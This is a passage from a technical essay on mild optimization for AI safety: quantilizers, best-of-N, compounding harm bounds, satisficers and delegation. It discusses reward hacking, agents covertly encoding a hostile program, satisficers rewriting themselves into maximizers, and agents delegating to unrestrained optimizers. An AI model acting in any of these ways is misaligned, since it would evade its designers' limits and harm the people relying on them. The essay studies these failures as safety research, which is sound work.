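which *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) derives from the fact that all N draws fall below rank u with probability uᴺ. The density never exceeds N, so best-of-N satisfies the ratio bound with 1/q = N.

Best-of-n sampling is slightly less useful than the quantilizer with the same guarantee. In the thousand-action example, best-of-100 averages a score of 990.6, compared with 995.5 for a 0.01-quantilizer. On the one-in-a-million task, it needs about 2.3 million samples for a 90 percent chance of success. Like the quantilizer, it is no more likely to exploit a large loophole than a small one, so best-of-100 takes action 1,000 about 9.5 percent of the time whether that action scores 1,000 or 2,000.

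Best-of-N also stays closer to γ on average. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-N Alignment Policy* proves that the KL divergence of best-of-N from γ is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, which researchers had commonly treated as the exact value. For N = 100, this bound is 3.6 nats, compared with up to 4.6 nats for a 0.01-quantilizer.

### Where true quality peaks

As N grows, the winner's expected score can only rise, but its true quality may rise and then fall, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a response that the reward model badly overrates.

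Suppose true quality equals the rank u, except that the top 1 percent of responses are exploits worth nothing. The expected true quality of best-of-N is then

$$\frac{N}{N+1}\,(0.99)^{N+1}.$$

Best-of-N starts at 0.49 for a single draw, peaks at 0.81 with N around 10, and falls to 0.36 at N = 100. A quantilizer peaks at 0.86 with q near 0.14, and at q = 0.01 it draws only exploits. The best N is roughly one over the square root of the share of exploits, so making exploits a hundred times rarer raises it only from about 10 to about 100.

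*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that, as N grows, true quality under best-of-N rises throughout, falls throughout, or has a single peak or a single trough. The paper calls the peak the hacking threshold, and its algorithm, HedgeTune, locates it from a set of responses with both scores and true quality. One test made the scores disagree with true quality on the top 5 percent of 60,000 responses. From about N = 50, drawing the answer at random with a tuned preference for high scores gave about 10 percent more true reward than always taking the highest-scoring one. When the score was always at odds with true quality, copying γ was best. The method works where a slower, better judge can supply the true quality, so it does not cover harms that nobody knows to look for.

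Some loss is unavoidable however the system selects. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assume that designers know the reward model's typical error ε on ordinary responses (the root of its mean squared error under γ). They compare any selection method with an ideal policy π\* and measure how far that policy is from γ by its coverage C, the average of π\*(a)/γ(a) over π\*'s own actions. For every method there is a case in which it falls short of such a policy by at least

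$$\tfrac14\,\varepsilon\sqrt{C}.$$

For a policy that always succeeds where γ succeeds with probability p, the coverage C is at least 1/p. If p is one in a million, √C is at least 1,000, so even an error of 0.001 can lower the score by a quarter of a point on a task worth one point. Designers of a very selective agent therefore need a very accurate U, even if they accept the harm multiplier. Huang and colleagues also show that best-of-N can match the best possible guarantee if coverage meets a strict condition and N is chosen well, but that it provably gets worse once N is too large. Their alternative avoids this decline by penalizing chi-squared distance from γ.

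Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the fall on three sets of reasoning problems, using a 3-billion-parameter language model and raising N from 1 to 512. They also trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and used its prediction error to penalize atypical ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Problems | Reward model, at its peak | Reward model, N = 512 | Reward model and penalty, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
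|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The reward model tended to score long answers with many steps higher. In one case it ranked a wordy wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved that answer to 996th. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model worked better at N = 512 than combining it with the penalty, so the stated utility made the results worse there. These results don't violate the harm bound, because it can't limit a failure as common as a wrong answer on BigBench-Hard.

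*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) finds that best-of-N remains open to reward hacking even when responses are judged by win rate, meaning how often people would prefer them to a competing response. A variant of best-of-N provably removes the reward hacking but may be too cautious in practice.

The same pattern appears less consistently in robots. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot's policy propose N short movements at a time, with N up to 75, and chose among them using a second simulator with deliberate errors. Over all 60 tasks, raising N from 1 to 75 increased safe completion from 43.8 to 47.0 percent, compared with 49.8 percent when the second simulator was accurate. But in one group of tasks near simulated human hands, safe completion fell from 82 percent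 at N = 30 to 70 percent at N = 75, and safety violations rose from 10 to 18 percent. Khattar and colleagues picked out this group because it showed the effect strongly, and the fall in safe completion amounts to six episodes out of 50.

Their count of individual decisions is more worrying. They rejected every movement that the faulty simulator predicted to be unsafe, but the chosen movement was still unsafe in 95 decisions at N = 5 and 161 at N = 75. No filter that relies on the same predictions can catch these cases. Choosing at random with a preference for high scores helped somewhat. When the simulated arm responded too weakly, this method raised safe completion at N = 75 from 48.7 to 53.0 percent and cut violations from 7.8 to 5.2 percent, though the best amount of randomness varied with the kind of error.

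## Keeping the harm bound over many decisions

Even if every decision satisfies the ratio bound, an agent can do far more than 1/q times as much harm as the reference policy over many decisions, because the multipliers compound.

### Two games

Taylor showed this with a pair of simple games. In each game the agent chooses a number between 0 and 1 and receives that much utility, and the reference policy γ chooses every number with equal probability. A quantilizer with q = 0.125 that treats the games separately chooses a number above 0.875 in both. If it instead chooses both numbers together, it ranks the pairs (x, y) by their sum and draws from the best eighth, the pairs with x + y ≥ 1.5.

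Now suppose harm occurs only when both numbers are above 0.875. This happens with probability 1/64 under γ. It always happens with the agent that chooses each number separately, so that agent's expected harm is 64 times γ's. It happens with probability 1/8 with the agent that chooses pairs, so that agent's expected harm is 8 times γ's, which is exactly the factor of 1/q that the bound allows.

Choosing separately gives an average stated utility of 1.875 here, compared with 1.667 for choosing pairs and 1 for γ. But an agent that chooses pairs with q = 1/64 has the same multiplier of 64 as one that chooses separately, and its average is slightly higher, about 1.882.

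For T decisions, multiplying the ratio bounds together gives

$$P(a_1,\dots,a_T)\;\le\;\left(\frac1q\right)^{T}\gamma(a_1,\dots,a_T).$$

The agent reaches this limit if all the harm lies in sequences where every action comes from the top fraction. An agent with q = 0.5 avoids only the worse half of its options, yet after 20 decisions its multiplier can be 2²⁰, or about a million. Keeping the total multiplier to 100 over 1,000 decisions requires q = 100^(−1/1000) ≈ 0.995 for each decision. The agent then rules out only the worst 0.5% of actions each time, which is close to imitation.

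The table applies this to the earlier example with 1,000 equally likely actions, each with a stated utility equal to its number. The agent now faces that choice 1,000 times in a row.

| How the agent chooses | Total stated utility gained over γ | Largest possible harm multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| One decision with q = 0.01, copying γ in the rest | 495 | 100 |
| Six decisions with q = 0.5, copying γ in the rest | 1,500 | 64 |
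| Every decision with q ≈ 0.995 | 2,300 | 100 |
| The whole sequence at once with q = 0.01 | 24,300 | 100 |
| Every decision with q = 0.01 | 495,000 | 10²⁰⁰⁰ |

Choosing the whole sequence at once gains about ten times as much as choosing step by step with the same guarantee. The difference grows with the length of the run. With the total multiplier fixed at 100, the gain from equally selective separate choices never exceeds about 2,303, however many decisions there are, while the gain from choosing whole sequences grows with the square root of their number. Even so, 24,300 is only about 5 percent of the possible gain. (Spreading the selection evenly beats concentrating it only because the decisions are all alike. If one decision matters far more than the others, the agent should save its selectivity for that one.)

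### Harms that add up

The last row of the table becomes much less alarming if the harm of a sequence is just the sum of the harms of its decisions, $c=\sum_t c_t(a_t)$. Taylor proved that the multiplier then stays at 1/q:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[c]=\sum_t\mathbb{E}_P[c_t(a_t)]\;\le\;\sum_t\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c_t(a_t)]=\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c].$$

The equalities hold because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, and the inequality is the single-decision theorem applied to each decision. In the two games, the multiplier for separate choices falls from 64 to 8. The proof requires that an action in one decision not change the options or risks in another.

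Some harms roughly add up, such as trading fees or scrapped parts. Taylor's counterexample shows how badly the assumption that harms add up can fail for others. A trading agent decides every minute whether to buy or sell one share of Google, and γ makes the choice by tossing a fair coin. Another computer adds a 0 to a file for each purchase and a 1 for each sale, and after a million trades it runs the file as a program. If the agent's trades encode a hostile AI, the computer runs it.

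Each minute, γ had a 50 percent chance of making the same trade as the agent, so if the harms from separate trades add up, the agent is at most twice as harmful as γ. But the probability that γ's trades would spell out a particular program, even one only 1,000 bits long, is about one in 10³⁰¹.

Taylor did not expect a quantilizer that treats each minute separately to do this, since nothing about a single minute's trade favors the pattern. But the additive bound would also approve an agent that does plan the pattern. She asked for a condition in between that permits separate quantilizing and forbids the program-writing agent, but left finding one as an open problem. One could assume that each harm depends on at most m decisions. An agent that makes its choices independently would then have a multiplier of at most (1/q)^m, however long it runs. But designers would have to guess m for harms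 they have not thought of.

Making each decision more cautious doesn't remove the problem, as a result about copyright shows. One proposed standard for generative models requires that no answer to a prompt be more than 2^k times as likely as under a safe model trained without a given work. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Aloni Cohen, 2025) uses coin flips as the safe model and proves that for any k above zero, a model can meet this standard on every prompt and still let a user reconstruct its entire training data with a probability above 99 percent. The number of prompts needed grows only polynomially with the length of the data and with 1/k.

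A biased coin shows how this is possible. If k = 0.1, no answer may be more than 1.07 times as likely as under the safe model, so if the safe model answers with a fair coin, the model may use one that lands heads 53.6 percent of the time. It can favor heads when the next bit of the data is 1 and tails when it is 0. After 1,000 tosses for one bit, the majority shows the right value about 99 percent of the time. Similarly, a trading agent with q = 0.93 could still transmit a program if the other computer took a majority over enough trades for each bit.

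Cohen's preferred remedy is to limit what a user can end up with after the whole exchange. Differentially private training is one way to do this. It caps how much any one training item can change the probabilities of the resulting model. The cap applies once, to the model as a whole, so asking more questions doesn't weaken it.

### Quantilal control

When actions change the agent's circumstances, the increase in expected harm relative to γ can compound again, even if harms add up across decisions. For example, a building might have 20 junctions in a row, with γ turning left half the time at each one. All harm comes from being in a room that can be reached only by turning left at every junction. A 0.5-quantilizer that ranks left turns higher ends up there every time, while γ does so in about one run in a million.

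Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, dealt with this by limiting how often the agent visits each state of the world. Her setting is a finite Markov decision process. There are finitely many states and actions, and the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. The agent receives a stated reward R(s) at each step, and later rewards count for less. The true reward subtracts a hidden penalty c(s) ≥ 0, and the designers know only that this penalty averages at most k under γ. Let $d_P(s)$ be the share of its time that a policy P spends in state s, with the same extra weight on early steps. Kosoy proved that the best possible guarantee is

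$$\max_P\left[\sum_s d_P(s)\,R(s)\;-\;k\,\max_s\frac{d_P(s)}{d_\gamma(s)}\right],$$

and she calls a policy that achieves it *quantilal*.

This is the quantilizer's guarantee with the ratio of visiting times in place of 1/q. In the building, a policy that always goes to the room now has a ratio of about a million, regardless of its ratio at each junction. If being in the room gives a reward of 1 per step and everything else gives 0, a patient agent goes there more often than γ only if k is below about one in a million. If the agent could divide its time freely among the states, the formula would give an ordinary quantilizer over states. Because it has to travel between states, there is no procedure as simple as drawing from a top fraction.

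Kosoy showed that there is a quantilal policy that depends only on the current state and the time, because any policy with memory has a counterpart without it that visits each state just as often, and the reward and penalty depend only on those visits. If rewards lose value by a constant factor at each step, the policy doesn't depend on the time either. In these respects it resembles an ordinary optimal policy, but it may have to randomize, and it can depend on where the agent starts, because the starting point changes which states γ is likely to visit.

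A policy with this guarantee is also practical to compute. The adversary chooses the penalty that leaves the agent worst off, and this choice is a linear program. Kosoy's algorithm finds a quantilal policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem's description. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the linear program has 2,000 unknowns and about 11,000 constraints. Checking every policy that assigns one fixed action to each state would mean checking 10¹⁰⁰⁰ policies, and would still miss those that randomize.

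These results assume that the penalty depends only on the current state and adds up over time. Harm from a combination of actions counts only if the state records the combination. In the trading case, designers could make the file part of the state, and the guarantee would then cover the hostile program. But tracking just the last 30 trades takes about a billion states, and tracking a million trades takes 2^1,000,000, so an algorithm that is polynomial in the number of states no longer helps. Designers also have to know the transition probabilities in advance. Kosoy left unknown environments, partly hidden states and continuous states to later work.

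### Choosing a whole policy once

An agent can keep the original guarantee, without assuming anything about how harms combine, by treating its entire policy as a single action. It quantilizes once over policies and then follows the policy it drew. The ratio bound covers every pattern of behavior, including the million trades, and the multiplier is 1/q for the whole run.

Carey framed the game experiments this way, treating a whole policy as the action and its return over an episode as the stated utility. In Hopper, however, the controller used the average predicted movement for each joint instead of drawing one at random, so the harm guarantee doesn't strictly apply. A guarantee for one episode also compounds over many episodes unless the total harm is the sum of the harms from each episode.

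The larger difficulty is computation, because an agent that samples has to draw and evaluate about 1/q complete plans. In the building, an agent that chooses turn by turn with q = 0.5 finds the route to the room after a few dozen draws, while one that draws complete routes needs about a million. Step-by-step selection is efficient because of the same compounding that makes it dangerous, so developers have a practical reason to prefer it.

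Choosing at random from the best policies can also provide much less variety than it seems to. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* points out that there may be many ways to reach and leave one corrupt state with a high observed reward. The top-scoring policies may then all collect their reward from that state and differ only in the routes they take to and from it.

The paper solves this by requiring the candidate policies to get their rewards from different states. The agent looks for non-overlapping sets of states, each of which gives one policy an average observed reward of at least δ, spread fairly evenly over the set. It then picks a state at random from all these sets and follows the policy for that state's set. The earlier guarantee of an average true reward of at least δ(1 − b/n) still holds, where n is now the total number of states in the sets.

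Suppose 100 separate loops have four states each, and in each loop two states give a reward of 1 and two give none. A policy that keeps circling one loop averages 0.5, so δ is 0.5 and n is 200. With two corrupt states the guaranteed average is 0.495, and nearly all of the shortfall from 1 comes from time spent passing through the states that give no reward. The paper describes this agent as unsuitable for practical use because it has to estimate the value of every stationary policy and then find the best collection of sets. In the boat race, though, going in circles scored only about 20 percent more than winning, so an agent willing to give up that much observed reward could probably choose from a large range of winning policies.

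### Budgets for long sequences

Language models make long chains of decisions, one for each token of text, and here researchers have found practical ways to limit the whole chain. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, wanted to stop a large model from reciting copyrighted books. Their reference policy is a small model trained only on openly licensed text. They limit the KL divergence from it over a whole passage, and use the fact that this divergence is the expected sum of the divergences at each token:

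$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\gamma)=\sum_t \mathbb{E}_P\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(P_t\,\|\,\gamma_t)\bigr].$$

If the budgets for each token sum to K, the total is therefore at most K. Finding the best distribution over whole passages is intractable, since the number of possible passages grows exponentially with their length. At each token, the method instead uses the distribution within the current budget that is closest to the large model's. It carries unused budget forward, and it starts with a smaller budget if the prompt looks like something the large model has memorized.

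He and colleagues tested this on passages of up to 200 tokens. With Llama 3.1 70B as the large model, settings that removed at least 75 percent of the excess copying still reached a factual accuracy of 0.53, compared with 0.09 for the small model alone. Carrying the budget forward worked better than giving every token the same limit, and better than following the large model until the whole budget ran out.

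A limit on KL allows enormous ratios for rare events, but He and colleagues also derived a version that limits the largest ratio. The logarithms of the ratios add up in the same way, so this version bounds the harm of a whole passage. But the budgets in their experiments are far too large for this. The smallest was 0.1 nats per token, which comes to 20 nats over 200 tokens and permits a ratio of about 485 million. Limiting the ratio to 100 over the same 200 tokens would require a budget of 0.023 nats per token.

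A fixed KL budget for an agent's entire lifetime may not be strict enough either if γ is a learned imitation of people. Cohen and colleagues proved that, for an ideal imitator, the budget that lets an agent switch to near-optimal pursuit of U does not grow with the number of steps remaining.

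## No incentive to create stronger optimizers

An agent can choose mildly among its plans and still do great damage if one of those plans is to build a second system that optimizes without restraint. To prevent this, the fourth requirement is that an agent gain nothing from becoming, building or delegating to a stronger optimizer.

A mildly optimizing agent needs a reason not to build stronger optimizers, because an agent that is merely indifferent may well build one. If an agent ranks painting a car itself equally with building a maximizer that paints the car, it has no incentive to build the maximizer but also no reason to refrain.

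### What counts against the limit

On Arbital, Yudkowsky compares the problem to human laziness. Someone clever enough may find that the easiest way to finish a job is to build an AI that does it. If mildness measured only the agent's own effort, handing the job to a maximizer would often be the mildest plan. So he also counts the successor's optimization, and accepts a successor only if it is as mild as its maker.

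A rule that exempts thermostats and other simple devices is hard to write, because the agent could assemble a powerful optimizer out of exempt parts. The same difficulty arises inside the agent, because at many steps of its reasoning, such as choosing a paint supplier, taking the highest-ranked option is as easy as taking a random good one. Yudkowsky concludes that a satisficer is sure to stay mild only if it runs on fixed, known algorithms that never maximize, and if it builds nothing more complicated than a pocket calculator.

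An agent can also create an optimizer by accident. If it searches a large space of programs for one that does a job well, the program it finds may also search for ways to score highly on some goal. *Embedded Agency* calls such a program a mesa-optimizer, and its goal only has to be useful in the cases the agent checked. Yudkowsky wants the optimizing power of such programs to count against the agent's limit as well.

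Taylor and colleagues hoped for a system with no incentive to modify itself or outsource computation. Designers could then adjust its abilities until its results were just good enough, without worrying that it would acquire more resources and start maximizing. The designs they knew of in 2016 dealt only with particular incentives, such as one to interfere with a shutdown button, and had major shortcomings.

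### From satisficer to maximizer

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2011 that a satisficer is likely to turn itself into a maximizer. His example is an agent that values paperclips and has a threshold of nine expected paperclips. Once it is 90 percent sure that it has made ten, it has met its threshold and stops making and counting them.

1. The agent can rewrite its own decision rule.
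2. A maximizer of U can expect at least as much U as a satisficer in the same position, because it takes the best option at every decision and a satisficer sometimes doesn't:

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{a maximizer acts}]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{a satisficer acts}].$$

3. So if some strategy would bring the satisficer to its threshold, becoming a maximizer and leaving the rest to the maximizer would do so too.
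4. If that strategy is complicated and the rewrite is simple, the rewrite is the easier way to reach the threshold.

Armstrong concluded that unless programmers ban every variant of this trick, people should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximizers. He allowed one exception to the inequality, for worlds where other agents punish the agent specifically for being a maximizer.

The inequality shows only that the rewrite is acceptable to a satisficer. The agent would favor the rewrite only if it also looked for easy plans first. Searching in that order was the main hope for keeping satisficers safe, but for an agent that can edit its own code, an extreme plan may be among the easiest.

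A commenter supplied a case in which the satisficer has to change. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, because 9 meets her threshold. Before the toss, her expected results are

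$$\tfrac12\cdot 8+\tfrac12\cdot 9=8.5\ \text{ as a satisficer},\qquad \tfrac12\cdot 8+\tfrac12\cdot 10=9\ \text{ as a maximizer}.$$

Only the maximizer reaches 9, so Sally rewrites herself.

The example depends on the exact numbers. If the losing prize were 9 or more, Sally would reach her threshold without changing, and if it were below 8, even a maximizer would fall short. She also doesn't have to become a maximizer, because she could instead raise her threshold to 10 or decide before the toss to refuse the first offer. A satisficer that chooses a complete strategy in advance already does the latter. It behaves exactly as a maximizer would in this game, but when several strategies meet the threshold, it can still use its original rule to choose among them.

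### What the threshold applies to

Sally's threshold applies to the expected number of paperclips. This is an odd way to be satisfied, since an agent with this rule would accept a gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, which has an expected value of 10. The alternative is to cap the utility of each outcome at 9 and then take the average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\min(\text{paperclips},\,9)].$$

With the cap, the gamble is worth almost nothing. In the game show, a tenth paperclip adds nothing, so the expected result is 8.5 whether or not Sally rewrites herself, and she has no reason to do it.

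But an agent that always takes the option with the highest capped value is already a maximizer, and it never stops checking its nine paperclips. Armstrong answered his critics along these lines. Agents with a threshold on expected utility tend to become maximizers, and agents with a capped utility are maximizers from the start. (Penalizing any excess over nine would give the agent a reason to reject a maximizer of paperclips, which is the idea behind agents with a target range.)

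Other critics asked why a satisficer that already expects to reach its threshold would change. It has no need to, but the threshold doesn't determine what else it does. Armstrong later decided that this was the more serious problem. He described a satisficer that needs an expected utility of 0.5 and can get it by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. It could just press the button, but it could also send out a subagent to turn the universe into cream cheese and then press the button, or become a maximizer of some unrelated goal that happens to involve pressing it. All these plans meet the threshold, so the agent's behavior depends on how it chooses among them.

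### Why choosing at random does not help

Choosing at random among the acceptable plans favors the most numerous kind of plan. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) proves a general version of this in joint work with Prasad Tadepalli. They call a decision rule *retargetable* if changing its utility function can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another, and show that many such rules tend to choose from the larger set.

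In a small example based on the video game Pac-Man, the player ends up with one of two fruits or with a ghost, which means death. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. For each agent, the table counts the assignments that make it more likely to end with a fruit and those that make it more likely to end with the ghost. The satisficer picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3, and the quantilizers use a reference policy that gives each outcome the same probability.

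| Agent | Fruit more likely | Equally likely | Ghost more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Minimizer | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Satisficer | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Quantilizer, q = 1/3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Quantilizer, q = 2/3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Even the agent that minimizes utility usually survives, since two of the three outcomes require survival. The general theorem applies when a set B of outcomes contains n copies of a set A, meaning that n different swaps of outcomes each turn A into a separate part of B without changing the full set of options. At least n times as many orders then favor B as favor A. If gaining resources or avoiding shutdown gives an agent 500 times as many possible outcomes, at least 500 times as many orders favor doing so. The theorem also covers agents that draw k options at random and take the best.

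For satisficers, the theorem assumes that the agent chooses uniformly among the acceptable options. For quantilizers, it assumes that γ is uniform over all the options, and Turner only conjectures an extension to uneven reference policies. This restriction matters because a uniform γ already favors the larger set before any optimization. Suppose instead that γ gives probability 0.999 to one modest option and divides the remaining 0.001 among 500 options that involve seizing resources. A 0.01-quantilizer then seizes resources at most 10 percent of the time, whatever its utility function.

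The theorem also relies on counting over reshuffled utilities, but designers don't choose a goal by shuffling utilities among outcomes. So it doesn't show that a particular satisficer will seek power, though it does undermine the idea that accepting "good enough" outcomes is safe by default.

### A designer and a verifier

If satisficing doesn't produce restraint by itself, designers have to add it. In *Creating a satisficer* (2015), Armstrong proposed a satisficer that would neither effectively help a maximizer of its own goal U nor effectively resist a minimizer of U. Such an agent would have no reason to create a successor that maximizes U.

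The design relies on two maximizers that disagree about almost everything except U. Let w be some other goal, which could be anything.

- The *designer* maximizes U − w. It doesn't know what U or w is, only that the upper limit of U is easy to approach. Its one possible action is to design a satisficer, which later receives U as its goal.
- The *verifier* maximizes εU + w, where ε is a small number. It sees the designer's whole chain of reasoning and can veto the satisficer. It decides as though someone will release it into the world at a later date.

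Both gain if the satisficer brings U close to its maximum. The verifier accepts the satisficer only if

$$\varepsilon\,\Delta U+\Delta w\;\ge\;0,$$

where Δ stands for the expected change from building it. If U rises by 1 and ε is 0.001, w can fall by at most 0.001. The designer, for its part, avoids anything that would raise w. And because the designer doesn't know which goal w is, the satisficer has to leave the prospects of nearly every goal where they were. A runaway maximizer of U would fail this test, since it would take resources that the verifier could later use for w.

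Taylor doubted that this would protect people. If none of the goals under consideration resembled human values, the satisficer might destroy what people care about without affecting any w. Armstrong replied that doing so would mean neutralizing people, which would make it easier for the verifier to pursue w later. The expected value of w would rise, so the designer would avoid doing this.

Taylor then found a counterexample to this reply. The satisficer sets up a lottery among maximizers of εU + w and εU − w for almost every possible w, and lets the winner take over the world. It sets the odds to keep the expected value of each w at its default level. Suppose there are 100 possible goals, each with a default value of 0.002. A winner that favors w moves it to 1, a winner that opposes w moves it to −1, and both leave the other 99 goals at 0. If the satisficer gives each goal's supporter a 0.6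 percent chance of winning and its opponent a 0.4 percent chance, every goal has an expected value of 0.006 − 0.004 = 0.002, the same as its default. The verifier has no reason to object, yet some powerful optimizer is certain to take over, probably one whose goal is far from human values.

Armstrong had suggested protecting the worst-affected goals by taking a soft minimum over all w instead of an average. The lottery passes that test too, because it preserves each goal's expected value. It would also pass Taylor's variant, in which a maximizer of εU + w and a maximizer of εU − w can both veto the satisficer. She suggested drawing w from the goals that a future system in control of the world might actually have, and trusting that human values are probable enough among them to count. This brings back the difficulty of specifying human values, at least approximately, which mild optimization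 was meant to ease.

### The quantilizer's answer

A satisficer can also break ties by drawing from γ. If t is its threshold, it takes each acceptable plan with probability

$$P(a)=\frac{\gamma(a)}{\gamma(U\ge t)}.$$

This makes it a quantilizer with q = γ(U ≥ t). It can still build a maximizer, but it seldom does if such actions are rare under γ. According to MIRI, maximizing can be a good way to satisfice, but it isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If an action drawn from γ hands the decision to an unrestrained maximizer once in ten million cases, a 0.01-quantilizer does so at most once in 100,000, however high the expected utility.

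This answer is weaker for hard tasks. Suppose one in a billion of γ's plans solves a problem directly, and one in a million builds a powerful optimizer that solves it half the time. With q = 0.01, the agent has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of success, almost all of it from building the optimizer. If the designers lower q to one in a million to make success likely, the agent builds the optimizer 99.9 percent of the time. Any simple, broad distribution over plans is likely to have this problem. It doesn't separate plans that create optimizers from plans that don't, so plans that create them may account for most of the probability at the top of the ranking.

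A similar problem arises when γ is a language model that predicts text. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that such a model is more likely to predict an AI's output when asked for work beyond what people normally produce. Suppose AI systems write one in 10,000 documents of some kind, and one in 100 of those meets a standard that only one in a million human documents meets. AI systems then wrote about half the documents that meet the standard, so a quantilizer that selects for it would imitate an AI author about half the time, without building one. According to the paper, predicting a future in which misaligned AI is likely to exist is highly unsafe.

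Defenders of the quantilizer can reply that a valid harm bound already covers successors, which is correct when the quantilizer makes a single choice of a whole policy. If γ's expected hidden harm is at most 10 units and a runaway optimizer would do a billion units of harm, the probability of creating one is at most 1 in 100 million for γ and 1 in a million for a 0.01-quantilizer. But the designers have to justify the figure of 10 for a γ broad enough to contain solutions to hard problems, and they can hardly do so by running γ and observing how often it causes accidents.

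Designers could instead put some of the caution into the goal, by drawing simple boundaries around familiar situations and giving a pessimistic score to anything outside them. The score would be the same whether the agent or a system it built crossed the boundary, so the agent couldn't get around the rule by building an optimizer. However, if the score depends on the state of the world, the agent also has a reason to stop people from crossing the boundaries.

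### When delegation is ordinary

Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to make the machine learning algorithms of the time show this problem. AI agents now routinely delegate work to other AI systems. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that agents need to split ambitious goals into parts and delegate them to other agents and to people. They say existing delegation methods rely on simple heuristics and don't cope well with unexpected failures. Delegation would not be bizarre under a reference policy that imitates such agents.

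Suppose γ delegates in 20 percent of its actions, and in 1 percent of those cases it hands the task to a system with no limit on how hard it optimizes, which makes up 0.2 percent of all actions. If those actions score best on U, a 0.01-quantilizer takes one of them 20 percent of the time, and a 0.002-quantilizer always does. A q-quantilizer's expected harm is still at most 1/q times that of γ, but γ's past record may no longer show how much harm γ itself would cause, because an action like "Give this to the best available model" can remain equally common for years while the model it refers to becomes far more capable.

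The system that receives the task may also be unable to judge it. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) studies a pair of language models. The first can refuse a task, handle it alone, or forward it, either unchanged or rewritten. The second sees only what the first passes on, so if the first leaves out sensitive context, the second may carry out a step that looks harmless but is part of an extreme plan.

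Some recent designs explicitly limit delegation rather than relying on it being rare. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) warns that delegation can widen an agent's authority, because a sub-agent may have different tools or memory from the agent that called it. Its rules prevent tools, budget and memory from expanding as a task passes down the chain. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) assigns agents to tiers based on robustness tests. An agent can pass its privileges only to a qualified sub-agent, and is penalized if that sub-agent fails. Each agent's tier depends on its weakest test result, and a chain of agents gets the lowest tier of any member, so agents can't gain privileges by combining their strengths.

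These rules resemble Yudkowsky's condition that a successor be as mild as its maker, but they limit permissions, and an agent can search very hard with few permissions. Checking each agent's mildness separately is also not enough. Suppose a 0.01-quantilizer asks a second 0.01-quantilizer for proposals and then picks at random from the best 1 percent of them. The final choice comes from the top 1 percent of the top 1 percent of γ, so together they form a 0.0001-quantilizer, with a harm multiplier of up to 10,000. To keep the multiplier at 100, designers would have to divide the limit between the agents, for example by giving each a q of 0.1.

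## Reflective consistency and reflective stability

Limits on what an agent may build are of little use if the agent can rewrite itself to remove them. An agent with access to its own code can evaluate its decision rule D the same way it evaluates anything else. Reflective consistency requires only that D be in App(D), the set of decision rules the agent approves. Reflective stability requires every rule in App(D) to be as mild as D.

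### Two verdicts on satisficers

Yudkowsky and Armstrong agree that satisficing is not reflectively stable, but they disagree about whether it is reflectively consistent. Yudkowsky says on Arbital that it is, because a satisficer is happy to construct another satisficer. Armstrong denies this, and a game-show example posted under his *Satisficers want to become maximisers* supports him. In that example, Sally expects 8.5 paperclips if she remains a satisficer, which is below her threshold of 9, so she cannot approve of remaining one by her own standard.

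The two verdicts rest on different tests of approval. One test looks at the successor's rule. It accepts any design that either does nothing or acts only on plans that meet the threshold, and a copy of the agent passes automatically because it has the same threshold. When Sally's copy accepts 9 paperclips after winning the toss, its plan meets her threshold. The other test looks at results:

$$\mathrm{App}(D)=\{D' : \mathbb{E}[U\mid D' \text{ decides from now on}]\ge t\}.$$

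Sally's copy fails this test, because its expected result is only 8.5.

"Own way of deciding" is also ambiguous. If Sally reaches 9 by raising her threshold to 10, she has still approved of a satisficer, but one with a higher threshold than her present one. If she chooses a complete strategy in advance, she has nothing to rewrite.

| What Sally must approve | Her verdict before the toss |
|---|---|
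| A successor that acts only on plans worth at least 9 | Approves a copy of herself |
| A successor with an expected result of at least 9, with the same threshold | Rejects it (8.5) |
| A successor with an expected result of at least 9, with any threshold | Approves a satisficer with a threshold of 10 |
| Herself, choosing a complete strategy in advance | Approves (9) |

Armstrong accepted the point about complete strategies but took it as further support, because such an agent already behaves as a maximizer in many situations. He added that if the agent couldn't be sure of working out every strategy beforehand, it might rewrite itself as a maximizer as a precaution. The test by results seems better for predicting what a capable agent will do with its own code, since an agent that plans ahead will compare results.

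According to Armstrong, requiring that a satisficer's expected utility never fall below the threshold in the future would not repair it. The agent would blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, because its expected utility couldn't fall if no new information arrived.

### Meliorizers

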